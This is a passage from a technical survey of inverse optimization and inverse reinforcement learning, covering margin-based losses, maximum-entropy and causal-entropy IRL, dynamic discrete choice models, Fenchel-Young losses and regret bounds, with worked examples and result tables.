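If decisions consist of zeros and ones, a linear margin can count the entries in which x′ differs from xᵢ. This count is the sum of xᵢ's entries plus (1 − 2xᵢ) · x′, where 1 is the vector of ones. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, point out that with this margin the dual is exact for problems such as shortest paths and bipartite matching, because the corners of their feasible regions have whole-number coordinates.

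*Learning Structured Prediction Models* (Taskar, Chatalbashev and colleagues, 2005) used convex optimization in this way for matchings and graph cuts. Its stated goal is to find parameters under which the model reproduces the correct answers in the training data. Apart from the margin, this is the problem Ahuja and Orlin solved as inverse optimization in 2001. As an alternative to the quadratic program, *Structured Prediction via the Extragradient Method* (Taskar, Lacoste-Julien and Jordan, 2005) treats training as a saddle-point problem, minimizing over parameters while maximizing over alternatives.

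### Maximum margin planning

The alternatives can also be policies. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, consider a mobile robot that plans its route using terrain features it senses, such as slope and vegetation. The planner needs a cost for every patch of ground. Engineers usually set these costs by hand and adjusted them until the robot behaved well, although they could easily have drawn the route they wanted on a map. Ratliff and colleagues learn the costs from such routes.

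Let the reward be r(s, a) = θ · f(s, a), where f lists the features and θ their weights. Each state-action pair also has a price ℓ(s, a) ≥ 0 for departing from the example, so a policy with occupancy measure d must lose by ℓ · d. The margin condition is

r · dᴱ + β ≥ max over d of (r + ℓ) · d.

The right side is an ordinary MDP with a modified reward. Replacing it by its dual gives

r · dᴱ + β ≥ Σ μ(s) v(s)

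v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + ℓ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every s and a.

Minimizing the length of θ and the shortfalls under these constraints is again a single quadratic program, whose size grows linearly with the number of state-action pairs and examples. If ℓ is zero, β is the suboptimality loss that Junca and Leiva penalize in their 2025 program. Ratliff and colleagues also suggest measuring the distance of θ from a prior guess, as Junca and Leiva do with r₀. The two programs, published 19 years apart, differ mainly in that Ratliff and colleagues add ℓ.

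For this step, Ratliff and colleagues cite Taskar and others and present their problem as structured prediction over policies. *Learning to Search* later describes maximum margin planning likewise, as a reduction of imitation learning to maximum-margin structured classification.

In the two-state example, the margin does not determine a unique reward vector. Suppose staying adds 1 per visit to the required margin, so the return from staying forever must be 2 below the expert's. The shortest reward vector that achieves this is (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3) for staying, going and being in state 2, which describes an agent that mildly dislikes waiting and mildly values both the move and the destination. But (−1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) achieve the same margin, since shaping cannot change the difference in return between two policies. The first vector is preferred only because it is the shortest, and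 the expert's behaviour provides no evidence for it over the others.

Solving the quadratic program is at least as hard as solving the MDP by linear programming, and in a companion paper, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Subgradient Methods for Maximum Margin Structured Learning*, call the direct approach intractable in practice. Their alternative relies on a fast planner. In each round the algorithm:

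1. adds ℓ to the current rewards and runs the planner;
2. totals the features along the planned route and along the example route;
3. moves θ towards the example's features and away from the planned route's, and shrinks θ slightly.

Adding ℓ makes plans that differ from the example score better during training, so the planner finds the alternative that violates the margin most. Without ℓ, the correction is essentially the one in Bärmann and colleagues' 2017 algorithm.

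Ratliff and colleagues also analyse the case where examples arrive one at a time. If some weight vector θ\* meets every margin, the total planning loss over n examples grows no faster than ‖θ\*‖√(n(1 + ln n)), so the average loss tends to zero. The bound does not depend on the size of the map. They note that if the margin were the same for every wrong path, the bound would depend on map size and be much weaker. This is a reason to use the growing margin, in addition to the intuition about near misses.

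In one experiment, the learner was trained separately on two sets of example routes over the same terrain, one that kept to the road and one that kept out of sight. On a different part of the map, the planner kept to the road after training on the first set and out of sight after training on the second. This shows that the same features can express quite different aims, but the comparison is qualitative and does not measure how often the method succeeds.

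### The margins in earlier IRL

Ng and Russell had already used a margin in 2000 to choose from the inverse-feasible set. Let q(s, a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a once in state s and following the expert's policy πᴱ afterwards. In the version that Chan and colleagues give, the analyst maximizes

Σₛ [ q(s, πᴱ(s)) − max over a ≠ πᴱ(s) of q(s, a) ]

minus a penalty on the size of the rewards, which must also stay within fixed limits.

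This margin is concave in the reward, although Chan and colleagues describe it as convex. The expert's policy is fixed, so every q(s, a) is linear in the reward. The maximum of linear functions is convex, and subtracting it from a linear function gives a concave one. Maximization requires a concave objective, and here the whole problem reduces to a linear program.

Ng and Russell compare single actions, whereas maximum margin planning compares whole policies. In the two-state example, staying once and then going reduces the agent's return by half as much as staying forever. Ng and Russell's margin is a sum over states, so a large gap in one state can make up for no gap in another. The margin doesn't increase when an action's consequences differ more from the expert's. Their method also requires the expert to be exactly optimal, because the constraints have no slack.

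Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm uses a margin differently, to choose each new policy. It gives the reward the form θ · f, where f is the feature vector and θ has length at most 1, and compares policies by the discounted sums of the features they visit. It starts with an arbitrary policy, then repeatedly finds the θ under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t and adds the best policy for that θ to the list. It stops when t is small.

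By duality, t equals the distance from the expert's feature totals to the nearest weighted average of the feature totals of the policies on the list. Once t is at most ε, picking one of these policies at random with these weights and following it gives a return within ε of the expert's under every reward in the class, including the true one. This solves the apprenticeship problem from the previous section for this class of rewards.

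Abbeel and Ng's margin therefore shrinks to zero as their algorithm succeeds, while Ratliff and colleagues try to preserve theirs. In the two-state example, suppose the list of policies starts with staying forever. The first θ points in the direction (−2, 1, 1), and the planner returns the policy of going at once, which is the expert's own. Once that policy is on the list, the best possible margin is 0, and θ = 0 already achieves it. The algorithm has found the right behaviour, but its final θ is not an estimate of what the expert values.

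### The incenter

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues derive a margin from the geometry of the inverse-feasible set. This set is a cone, and each alternative x′ can form one of its walls, which consists of cost vectors that give x′ and the observed decision the same objective value. The incenter is the direction inside the cone whose angle to the nearest wall is largest. Equivalently, it is the axis of the widest circular cone that fits inside the set.

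The sine of the angle between c and the wall for x′ is c · (x′ − xᵢ) divided by ‖c‖ ‖x′ − xᵢ‖. Fixing ‖c‖ = 1, the problem is to maximize ρ subject to

c · (x′ − xᵢ) ≥ ρ ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ for every i and x′.

The vectors of length 1 form the surface of a sphere, which is not convex. But if the cone has an interior, the best ρ is positive, and dividing c by ρ gives the convex problem

minimize ‖c‖ subject to c · (x′ − xᵢ) ≥ ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ for every i and x′.

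This is the structured support vector machine without slack, with Euclidean distance as the required margin. A margin that grows with distance thus keeps the objective at an equal angle, at least, from every wall. Each wall comes from an observation, so the incenter tolerates the largest error in the direction of any wall before the data contradict it. (An earlier proposal, the circumcenter, guards against the worst possible true objective instead and is intractable to compute in general.)

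For the traveller's two trips, the incenter is w = 0.58, which implies a switch of route at a toll of about 3.77. But the incenter depends on angles, which change with the units. If the analyst records tolls in a currency unit a hundred times smaller, the incenter for the same data implies a switch at about 3.67 in the old units, so the two analyses forecast different routes at a toll of 3.7. Anyone who uses the incenter therefore has to choose the scale of each feature deliberately.

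### The augmented suboptimality loss

The incenter needs a cone with an interior, and noisy decisions often leave none. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues respond by adding slack, as in the structured support vector machine, and obtain what they call the augmented suboptimality loss:

max over x′ of { θ · φ(s, xᵢ) − θ · φ(s, x′) + Δ(xᵢ, x′) }.

Here, s is the observed signal and φ lists features of the signal and the decision. The formula is the structured hinge loss with costs in place of scores. The training problems also coincide if the set of decisions is finite, the penalty on θ is its squared Euclidean length, θ is otherwise unconstrained, and Δ is the error measure of the prediction task. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues state the equivalence for maximum margin planning, where Δ counts the entries in which two decisions differ and the features are linear in the decision. They claim only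 a close relation to the general structured support vector machine.

Their main extension covers decisions that mix continuous and whole-number variables. The dualization above does not apply directly because distance is convex, and maximizing a convex function is generally hard. They measure distance between the continuous parts by the largest difference in any coordinate. With u coordinates, this is the maximum of 2u linear functions, and they dualize each one separately for every combination of the whole-number variables. When the decisions are purely continuous, the costs are linear, and Δ is zero, the method reduces to classical inverse linear optimization.

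Margins work less well for continuous decisions. An observed decision in the middle of a flat side of the feasible region can be optimal, but then moving along that side does not change the objective value, so the decision is no better than its neighbours there. Its augmented loss stays above zero even under the true objective. To guarantee that every optimal decision can have zero loss, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues need an assumption that they call strong and that does not hold in general.

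They compared methods on small random problems, with 100 training examples and ten random true cost vectors in each setting. The first setting had six yes-or-no variables and exactly optimal decisions. The second had ten yes-or-no variables, and the decision maker's cost vector received fresh random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05, before each decision. The third had six continuous and six yes-or-no variables, without noise. The table gives the total computing time in seconds.

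| Method | Exact decisions | Noisy decisions | Mixed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any objective that fits | 69 | – | – |
| Suboptimality loss | – | 230 | 607 |
| Incenter or augmented loss | 98 | 241 | 694 or 7,060 |
| Circumcenter | 1,323 | – | 5,954 |
| Cutting planes | 206 | 440 | 981 |
| Distance between observed and predicted decisions | 236 | 6,192 | 1,336 |

The margin methods recovered the costs and the decisions more accurately than the other methods in the table in all three settings. Adding the margin to the suboptimality loss increased computing time by only about 5 per cent in the noisy setting. In the mixed setting, extending the margin to the continuous variables (the longer time in the table) took ten times as long and was only slightly more accurate. A version of the incenter that fits an ellipsoidal cone matched the ordinary incenter on exact decisions but took 915 seconds.

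These tests probably favour central estimates. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues drew the true costs uniformly from a box, so all cost vectors in the box that fit exact decisions are equally likely to be true, and a vector near the middle of that set is a good guess on average. Real decision makers may have objectives with many weights near zero. In the noisy comparison, the two losses also differed in how they fixed the scale of the costs, so the margin may not account for all of the improvement.

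A final experiment used records of 198 breast cancer patients. From 32 measurements, the method predicted whether the disease would return, and either the months until it returned or the months the patient was known to have stayed free of it. Over 20 random splits of the data, the full augmented loss gave an average error of 27.33 months and a misclassification rate of 21 per cent, compared with 27.44 months and 21.25 per cent for separate regression and classification models. The disease returned in 47 of the patients, so predicting no recurrence for everyone would be wrong about 24 per cent of the time. The records contain patients' outcomes, which nobody chose by minimizing a cost, so the experiment is structured prediction, although Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues call it inverse optimization and interpret the data as the decisions of an expert such as a doctor.

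## Choosing the objective that makes the observed behaviour most probable

Real travellers are inconsistent. Suppose the traveller takes A on eight of ten trips under the original tolls. Only a weight of 0.5 makes both routes optimal, and minimizing the average suboptimality loss gives the same weight. Adding a required margin of 1 moves the estimate to 0.75. Neither estimate would change if the traveller had taken A on only six trips, so these methods discard the evidence about how strongly the traveller prefers A.

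An explicit model of error can use that evidence. Suppose the traveller sometimes takes the worse route, but does so less often when the difference in cost is larger:

probability of A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4w − 2)/τ)).

Here 4w − 2 is A's advantage over B, and τ measures how noisy the choices are. With τ = 1, the weight that makes eight trips out of ten on A most probable is 0.85, and for six out of ten it is 0.60. With choices under two sets of tolls, we can estimate τ as well. If the traveller takes A on eight trips out of ten at the original tolls and on four out of ten when A's toll is 5, the estimates are w = 0.64 and τ = 0.40. We can estimate the scale of the objective relative to the noise from errors, but not from perfect choices, because multiplying both weights by ten would make trips on the worse route much rarer. If the formula for the errors is wrong, the estimated weights can be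 wrong too.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied this idea to sequences of decisions in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They objected that maximum margin planning does badly when no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This happens often, because people make mistakes and the planner's model may leave out things they care about.

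### Maximum entropy with matched features

The derivation starts from feature matching, which is also the goal of Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm. Let f(ζ) be the feature totals along a trajectory ζ, and let f̂ be their average over the demonstrations. Feature matching requires the learner's expected feature totals to equal f̂.

However, many distributions over trajectories can match the same averages. Suppose the traveller also has a third route, C, with time 2 and toll 2, and the average trip has time 1.5 and toll 2.5. Splitting the trips equally between A and C produces these averages, and so does taking A three times out of four and B otherwise. Each of these distributions gives one route zero probability, which the averages do not justify.

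Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the largest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ). Entropy is highest when all trajectories are equally probable, so the chosen distribution departs from equal probabilities only as far as is needed to match the averages. In the example, A has a probability of 61.6 per cent, C 26.8 per cent and B 11.6 per cent.

The general problem is to

maximize −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̂ and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

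Let θ be the multipliers on the matching constraints and ν the multiplier on the last one. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + ν = 0,

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(ζ)).

Statisticians call this an exponential family. The multipliers act as reward weights: trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e. Substituting the formula back into the problem gives the dual,

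minimize log Z(θ) − θ · f̂.

Now take the formula as given and fit θ by maximum likelihood. The average negative log-likelihood of n demonstrations is

−(1/n) Σ log P(ζᵢ) = log Z(θ) − (1/n) Σ θ · f(ζᵢ) = log Z(θ) − θ · f̂,

which is the dual objective. Maximizing entropy under feature matching and maximizing likelihood in this family are the same problem.

The gradient of the dual objective is Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̂, the expected features minus the observed ones. (Ziebart and colleagues maximize the log-likelihood, so their gradient has the opposite sign.) Each step of gradient descent raises the weights of features whose observed values exceed the expected ones. Maximum margin planning makes a similar correction, but it compares the example with a single planned route instead of an average over all routes. The second derivative is the covariance matrix of the features, so the objective is convex,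 but it can be flat in some directions. In the three-route example, time and toll add up to 4 on every route, so we can infer only that a unit of time is 0.83 worse for the traveller than a unit of toll.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their road network had over 300,000 segments, which they described with 22 features such as road type and turns. They trained on about 1,850 trips and predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their origins and destinations.

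| Method | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Turn-by-turn model, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Turn-by-turn model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The turn-by-turn model makes each turn's probability depend on the best route available after it, so equally good routes can get different probabilities when roads branch unevenly. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the destination, and two of them share their first road. The model gives each first road half the trips, so the route with its own first road gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a third.

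Maximum-entropy IRL predicts routes modestly better than the best alternative in the table, by about one percentage point. Its advantage is clearer in assigning probabilities to routes, which maximum margin planning cannot do. A typical trip was nearly three times as probable under maximum-entropy IRL as under the turn-by-turn model (average log-probabilities of −6.85 and −7.91). To save computation, though, Ziebart and colleagues compared each trip only with a fixed class of reasonably good routes.

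### Random transitions and causal entropy

The taxi model treats the result of every turn as certain. When transitions are random, a trajectory depends on chance as well as choice. The 2008 method then multiplies each trajectory's exponential weight by the probabilities of its transitions. This approximation assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

The approximation can go badly wrong when that assumption fails. Suppose a safe road has a reward of 0, and a risky road has a reward of 2 if it is clear and −2 if it is blocked, with equal probability. Both roads have an expected reward of 0. But the risky road's weight is (e² + e⁻²)/2, or 3.76, while the safe road's is 1, so the approximation predicts that the driver takes the risky road 79 per cent of the time. An analyst who saw a driver use the two roads equally often would infer that the risky road had an unobserved penalty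 of about 1.3.

Treating the day's road conditions as known in advance does not solve the problem, because the model then predicts that the driver takes the risky road on 88 per cent of the days when it is clear and 12 per cent of the days when it is blocked. A driver who doesn't know the conditions before choosing a road could not do this.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, therefore let each action depend only on what the agent has seen so far. They maximize the causal entropy,

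Σₜ H(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

where H is the entropy of the action given that history. Ordinary conditional entropy would condition each action on the later states too. The features must still match, and the transition probabilities are fixed, so the agent can choose its actions but not its luck.

The solution is a smoothed version of the Bellman equation. In the discounted case, with τ as the weight on entropy, the soft Bellman equations are

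q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

v(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(q(s, a)/τ)

π(a | s) = exp((q(s, a) − v(s))/τ).

We get the last two lines by choosing the action probabilities at one state to maximize expected q plus τ times entropy, using the same Lagrangian argument as before. As τ shrinks to zero, v(s) approaches the largest q(s, a), and we recover the ordinary Bellman equation. In the risky-road example, both roads have q = 0, so the driver takes each half the time.

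These equations are much more useful than the exact optimality conditions when behaviour is imperfect. For the expert in the two-state example who stays with probability 0.1, the exact conditions allowed only rewards that make staying and going equally good. With τ = 1, the soft Bellman equations instead give r(go) + r(2) − 2r(stay) = 4.5, a strong preference for going.

Rearranging the equations also gives every reward that fits a known policy:

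r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + τ log π(a | s).

This is the recipe for the inverse-feasible set with the penalty g(s, a) replaced by −τ log π(a | s). The penalty was a free choice there, but here it depends on how rarely the expert takes the action. For the city with 100 junctions and four turns at each, the choice probabilities give 300 equations, where optimality gave 300 inequalities. The 100 values v(s) remain free and correspond to potential-based shaping.

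Entropy maximization also has a justification that does not depend on people making this kind of error. Ziebart and colleagues prove that, among predictors that use only past information, the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss over all behaviour with the given feature averages. This is a good reason to use this policy for forecasting, but weaker support for treating θ as what the demonstrator values.

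One test used five noisy trajectories of 100 steps from a simulated helicopter trying to hover. Maximum margin planning learned a poor controller because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The controller learned with maximum causal entropy did better than the demonstrations under the true cost. With quadratic costs and linear dynamics, the fitted policy is an optimal controller plus random noise, so removing the noise can only reduce the cost. In other control problems, this improvement is not guaranteed.

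*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends the causal entropy method to large populations of interacting agents. With linear rewards, the dual problem is again convex.

### The same model in econometrics

Economists had been estimating this model for two decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rust used it in 1987 to study when a bus company's maintenance manager replaced engines. Economists assume that the agent never errs. Each action a gives the agent the reward r(s, a) plus a shock εₐ, which the agent observes before choosing but the analyst does not observe.

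Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models are equivalent. The shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values. The agent picks the action with the largest q(s, a) + εₐ. For shocks with unit scale and location zero, the probability that every one of these sums is below x is

Π exp(−exp(−(x − q(s, a)))) = exp(−exp(−(x − log Σ exp q(s, a)))),

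where the product and the sum run over actions. The largest sum therefore also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted by log Σ exp q(s, a). If we recentre the shocks to have mean zero, this shift is its expected value, which is v(s) in the soft Bellman equations with τ = 1. A similar calculation gives the same choice probabilities. Both models therefore imply the same distribution of states and actions for any reward, and no amount of behavioural data can distinguish them.

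The two accounts can nevertheless lead to opposite advice. For the traveller who chooses A on 80 per cent of trips, A's advantage is log 4, or 1.39, when τ = 1. Always taking A would leave the traveller better off by 0.28 per trip on average if the trips on B are mistakes, but worse off by 0.22 if they reflect private reasons, such as an errand near B.

Private shocks also make future choices valuable, because the agent can wait for a good shock. In the two-state example with all rewards zero, the model predicts that the agent stays 62 per cent of the time, since going gives up every later choice. This prediction is sensible if the shocks are real benefits but makes little sense if the randomness is error.

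The methods of computation overlap too. Rust's algorithm solves the Bellman equation for each candidate reward inside an outer search for the reward that makes the observed choices most probable, much as causal-entropy IRL solves the soft Bellman equations before each gradient step. Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that the analyst can avoid solving the decision problem again for every candidate, because differences in q equal differences in the logarithms of the choice probabilities, which the analyst can estimate directly from the data.

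Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* that the maximum-entropy derivation, which relies on feature matching, requires a reward that is linear in its features, while maximum likelihood for a dynamic discrete choice model also allows nonlinear rewards. They credit an earlier paper by Zeng and others with showing that the maximum-entropy and maximum-likelihood problems are dual when the reward is linear.

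### Maximum likelihood and the min-max objective

There is another way to fit a reward, which is to minimize how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy. With an entropy term, this becomes

minimize over r the maximum over π of r · (dπ − d̂) + τH(π),

where dπ is the occupancy measure of π, d̂ is the observed one, and H(π) is the policy's causal entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, establish when this min-max objective agrees with maximum likelihood. They consider problems with T steps and no discounting.

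Let J(r) be the best achievable sum of expected reward and τ times entropy. A trajectory's min-max loss is J(r) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ). Its likelihood loss is −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ), where π is the soft-optimal policy for r. By the soft Bellman equations,

−τ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = vₜ(sₜ) − r(sₜ, aₜ) − E[vₜ₊₁(s′) | sₜ, aₜ].

Now define

δₜ = vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − E[vₜ₊₁(s′) | sₜ, aₜ],

which measures the luck of the transition: it is positive when the agent reaches a better state than expected. Substituting it gives

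−τ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = vₜ(sₜ) − vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − r(sₜ, aₜ) + δₜ.

Adding these equations over all T steps cancels every value except v₁(s₁). That value equals J(r) plus δ₀, the luck of the starting state. Hence

−τ Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = J(r) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + Σ δₜ.

The likelihood loss, multiplied by τ, is therefore the min-max loss plus the total luck. The expected value of δₜ is zero whatever policy produced the data, so with unlimited data the two methods have the same solutions, even if no reward in the class explains the demonstrator. If the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, every δₜ is zero and the two methods also have the same solutions on any finite sample.

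With random transitions and finite data, lucky and unlucky outcomes may not balance out. On such data, the estimate in the 2010 paper by Ziebart and colleagues is only approximately the maximum-likelihood one, though the paper describes it that way.

The difference affects computation. The min-max objective is convex in r because it is a maximum, over policies, of functions that are linear in r apart from a constant. Adding the luck terms can destroy this convexity because they contain one value function minus the average of others.

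Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two steps, two states x and y, two actions a and b, and τ = 1. The agent starts in x. Action a leads to y, while b leads to x or y with equal probability. The agent earns nothing in the first step. In the second step, a earns θₓ in state x and θᵧ in state y, and b earns nothing. The data consist of one trajectory, in which the agent takes b, happens to reach y, and then takes a. The pair of rewards in the middle row of the table is the midpoint between the pairs in the other two rows.

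| (θₓ, θᵧ) | Min-max loss | Luck | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| (−1, 3) | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The likelihood loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end, so it is not convex. An algorithm that moves downhill could therefore stop at a poor reward.

The min-max loss is convex, but it uses limited data less efficiently than the likelihood loss. It treats the agent's arrival in state y as part of the behaviour that the reward must explain, even though the agent got there partly by chance. The likelihood loss considers only the actions, given the states in which the agent took them. In a footnote to their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues noted that removing the variance caused by random transitions would use limited data better but make the log-likelihood non-convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove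 that the squared error of the min-max estimate falls in proportion to 1/n for n trajectories. It is not known whether any practical algorithm can also achieve the best possible accuracy under random transitions.

### Setting the entropy weight to zero

Without the entropy term, the min-max objective is

minimize over r the maximum over d of r · (d − d̂).

The inner maximum is the suboptimality loss over occupancy measures, which apprenticeship learning also minimizes in its dual form.

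The two-route problem shows how the objectives separate as τ falls. For one trip on A, the min-max loss is

τ log(1 + exp((2 − 4w)/τ)).

At w = 0.49, the likelihood loss multiplied by τ equals 0.71 when τ = 1 and 0.09 when τ = 0.1, and it approaches the suboptimality loss of 0.04 as τ goes to zero. In the same limit, the likelihood loss itself grows without bound for every weight below 0.5 and goes to zero for every weight above 0.5. Maximum likelihood then shows only whether a weight explains the trip, while the min-max loss still measures how badly a weight fails to explain it.

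## One formula for the suboptimality, margin and entropy losses

The min-max loss and its limit, the suboptimality loss, belong to a larger family that also contains the structured hinge loss. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (Blondel, Martins and Niculae, 2019) gives the general formula for supervised learning, where models maximize scores instead of minimizing costs. To match the paper's signs, let r = −c, so that minimizing c · x becomes maximizing r · x.

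### The definition and its consequences

A regularizer Ω assigns a number to every decision, and this number is infinite if the decision is not allowed. The regularized forward problem is

maximize r · x′ − Ω(x′) over x′.

Let x̂ be a solution and Ω\*(r) the maximum value. Mathematicians call Ω\* the convex conjugate of Ω. The Fenchel-Young loss for an observed decision x is

L(r; x) = Ω\*(r) + Ω(x) − r · x.

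This is the amount by which x falls short of the best decision in the regularized problem. It cannot be negative, because the maximum Ω\*(r) is at least r · x − Ω(x). It is zero exactly when x is a solution.

The loss is also convex in r for the same reason as the min-max loss: Ω\* is a maximum of affine functions of r. Ω does not need to be convex.

For any other objective r′, the old solution x̂ is still available, so Ω\*(r′) ≥ r′ · x̂ − Ω(x̂) = Ω\*(r) + (r′ − r) · x̂. Subtracting r′ · x and adding Ω(x) gives

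L(r′; x) ≥ L(r; x) + (r′ − r) · (x̂ − x).

The predicted decision minus the observed one is therefore a subgradient, the slope of a line that touches the loss at r and never rises above it. If Ω is strictly convex, x̂ is unique and the subgradient is an ordinary gradient. Bärmann and others' algorithm, maximum margin planning and maximum-entropy IRL have similar updates because they all use this difference, although they compute the prediction differently.

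### Deriving the members

**Suboptimality loss.** Let Ω be zero on the feasible decisions and infinite elsewhere. Then Ω\*(r) is the largest feasible r · x′, and the loss is

max over x′ of r · x′ − r · x.

Sakaue and colleagues point out that this is the suboptimality loss when costs replace scores. In structured prediction, it is the structured perceptron loss. The properties above hold even if the observed decision is not optimal or the feasible set is not convex, so they also apply to whole-number decisions.

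**Structured hinge loss.** Now subtract the required margin, so that Ω(x′) = −Δ(x, x′) on the feasible decisions. The margin between x and itself is zero, so the loss is

max over x′ of { r · x′ + Δ(x, x′) } − r · x.

This regularizer depends on the observed decision, which is unavailable for new cases, so the model predicts those by maximizing r · x′ alone.

**Conditional random field loss.** A conditional random field, which Lafferty and others introduced in 2001, gives each output a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. To obtain its loss, allow mixtures of decisions, and let −Ω(x′) be the largest entropy of any distribution over decisions whose average is x′. Maximizing expected score plus entropy gives probabilities proportional to exp(r · x′), by the same Lagrangian argument as for maximum-entropy IRL, and a maximum value of log Σ exp(r · x′). If x is a corner of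 the set of mixtures, only one distribution has x as its average. Its entropy is zero, so the loss is

log Σ exp(r · x′) − r · x,

the negative log-likelihood of x. With trajectories as the decisions, this is the 2008 maximum-entropy loss for deterministic transitions.

**Min-max IRL.** In an MDP, let the decision be an occupancy measure d. Let Ω(d) be −τ times the causal entropy of its policy, and infinite if d violates the flow constraints. Then Ω\*(r) is J(r), the best sum of expected reward and τ times entropy, and the loss for observed data d̂ is

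J(r) − r · d̂ + Ω(d̂).

The last term does not depend on r, and dropping it leaves the min-max loss, which can be negative when transitions are random. This is because a small sample may have better outcomes than any policy achieves on average, in which case the data violate the flow constraints. Suppose a road with no alternative leads to a state with reward R half the time, and the one recorded driver reached it. The loss is R/2 − R, which falls without limit as R grows. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prevent this by keeping the reward parameters within a ball.

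They also show that min-max IRL includes behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood. If the candidate rewards have the form τ log π(a | s), every value in the soft Bellman equations is zero. J(r) is then zero too, so the loss is −τ Σ log π(a | s).

**Squared norm.** Let Ω(x′) = ½‖x′‖² on mixtures of feasible decisions. The prediction is then the mixture closest to r, and the loss is

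½‖x − r‖² − ½‖x̂ − r‖².

The closest mixture often gives some decisions zero weight. In the three-route example with w = 0.75, the squared norm on the shares of trips gives A 75 per cent, C 25 per cent and B nothing, while entropy with τ = 1 gives B 19 per cent. The loss is also smooth. For one trip on A with only the two original routes available, it reaches zero at w = 0.75, as the hinge loss with a margin of 1 does, but it flattens gradually where the hinge loss has a corner. Without constraints, x̂ equals r and the formula gives ordinary squared error.

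| Regularizer | Loss | Prediction | Field of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on feasible decisions | Suboptimality or structured perceptron loss | Best decision | Inverse optimization and structured prediction |
| Minus the required margin | Structured hinge loss | Best decision; in training, the worst violator of the margin | Structured prediction |
| Negative entropy over decisions | Conditional random field loss | Average decision under exponential probabilities | Structured prediction |
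| Negative causal entropy over occupancy measures | Min-max loss, up to a constant | Occupancy measure of the soft-optimal policy | IRL |
| Half the squared norm | Difference of squared distances | Closest mixture of decisions | Classification, then structured prediction |

### Why the suboptimality loss and regret add up

In online learning, a learner chooses an objective rₜ before seeing round t, and researchers compare its loss with that of a fixed objective r\*. Convexity gives

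L(rₜ; xₜ) − L(r\*; xₜ) ≤ gₜ · (rₜ − r\*),

where gₜ is a subgradient at rₜ. The right side is the linearized regret, which uses "regret" in its online-learning sense. Researchers usually bound it instead of the left side because linear functions are easier to handle.

Sakaue and colleagues apply this to the suboptimality loss. The subgradient is x̂ₜ − xₜ, so the linearized regret is

(rₜ − r\*) · (x̂ₜ − xₜ).

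This is the sum that Bärmann and others' algorithm drives down, the suboptimality loss plus the estimate loss, r\* · (xₜ − x̂ₜ). The inequality shows why the sum includes the estimate loss. Subtracting the inequality's left side from its right leaves the largest feasible r\* · x′ minus r\* · x̂ₜ, which is the true regret of the recommended decision. A user of the recommendations cares about this difference, whereas in most applications of online learning it is only slack in the bound.

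If the agent always chooses optimally, a bound on the sum also limits regret. For n non-negative weights that add up to one, Sakaue and colleagues obtain a bound of 16K√(T ln n) over T rounds, where K is the largest difference between two feasible decisions in any coordinate. The bound is weak for small samples. For the traveller at the original tolls, K is 2, and it guarantees an average below 0.1 only after about 71,000 trips.

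A faster rate is possible if the best decision is always clearly better than the others. The gap assumption is that some G > 0 satisfies

r\* · (xₜ − x′) ≥ G‖xₜ − x′‖ for every alternative x′ in every round.

Let S be the total linearized regret. The proof combines two inequalities:

1. The algorithm guarantees S ≤ C√(Σ‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖²) for some constant C.
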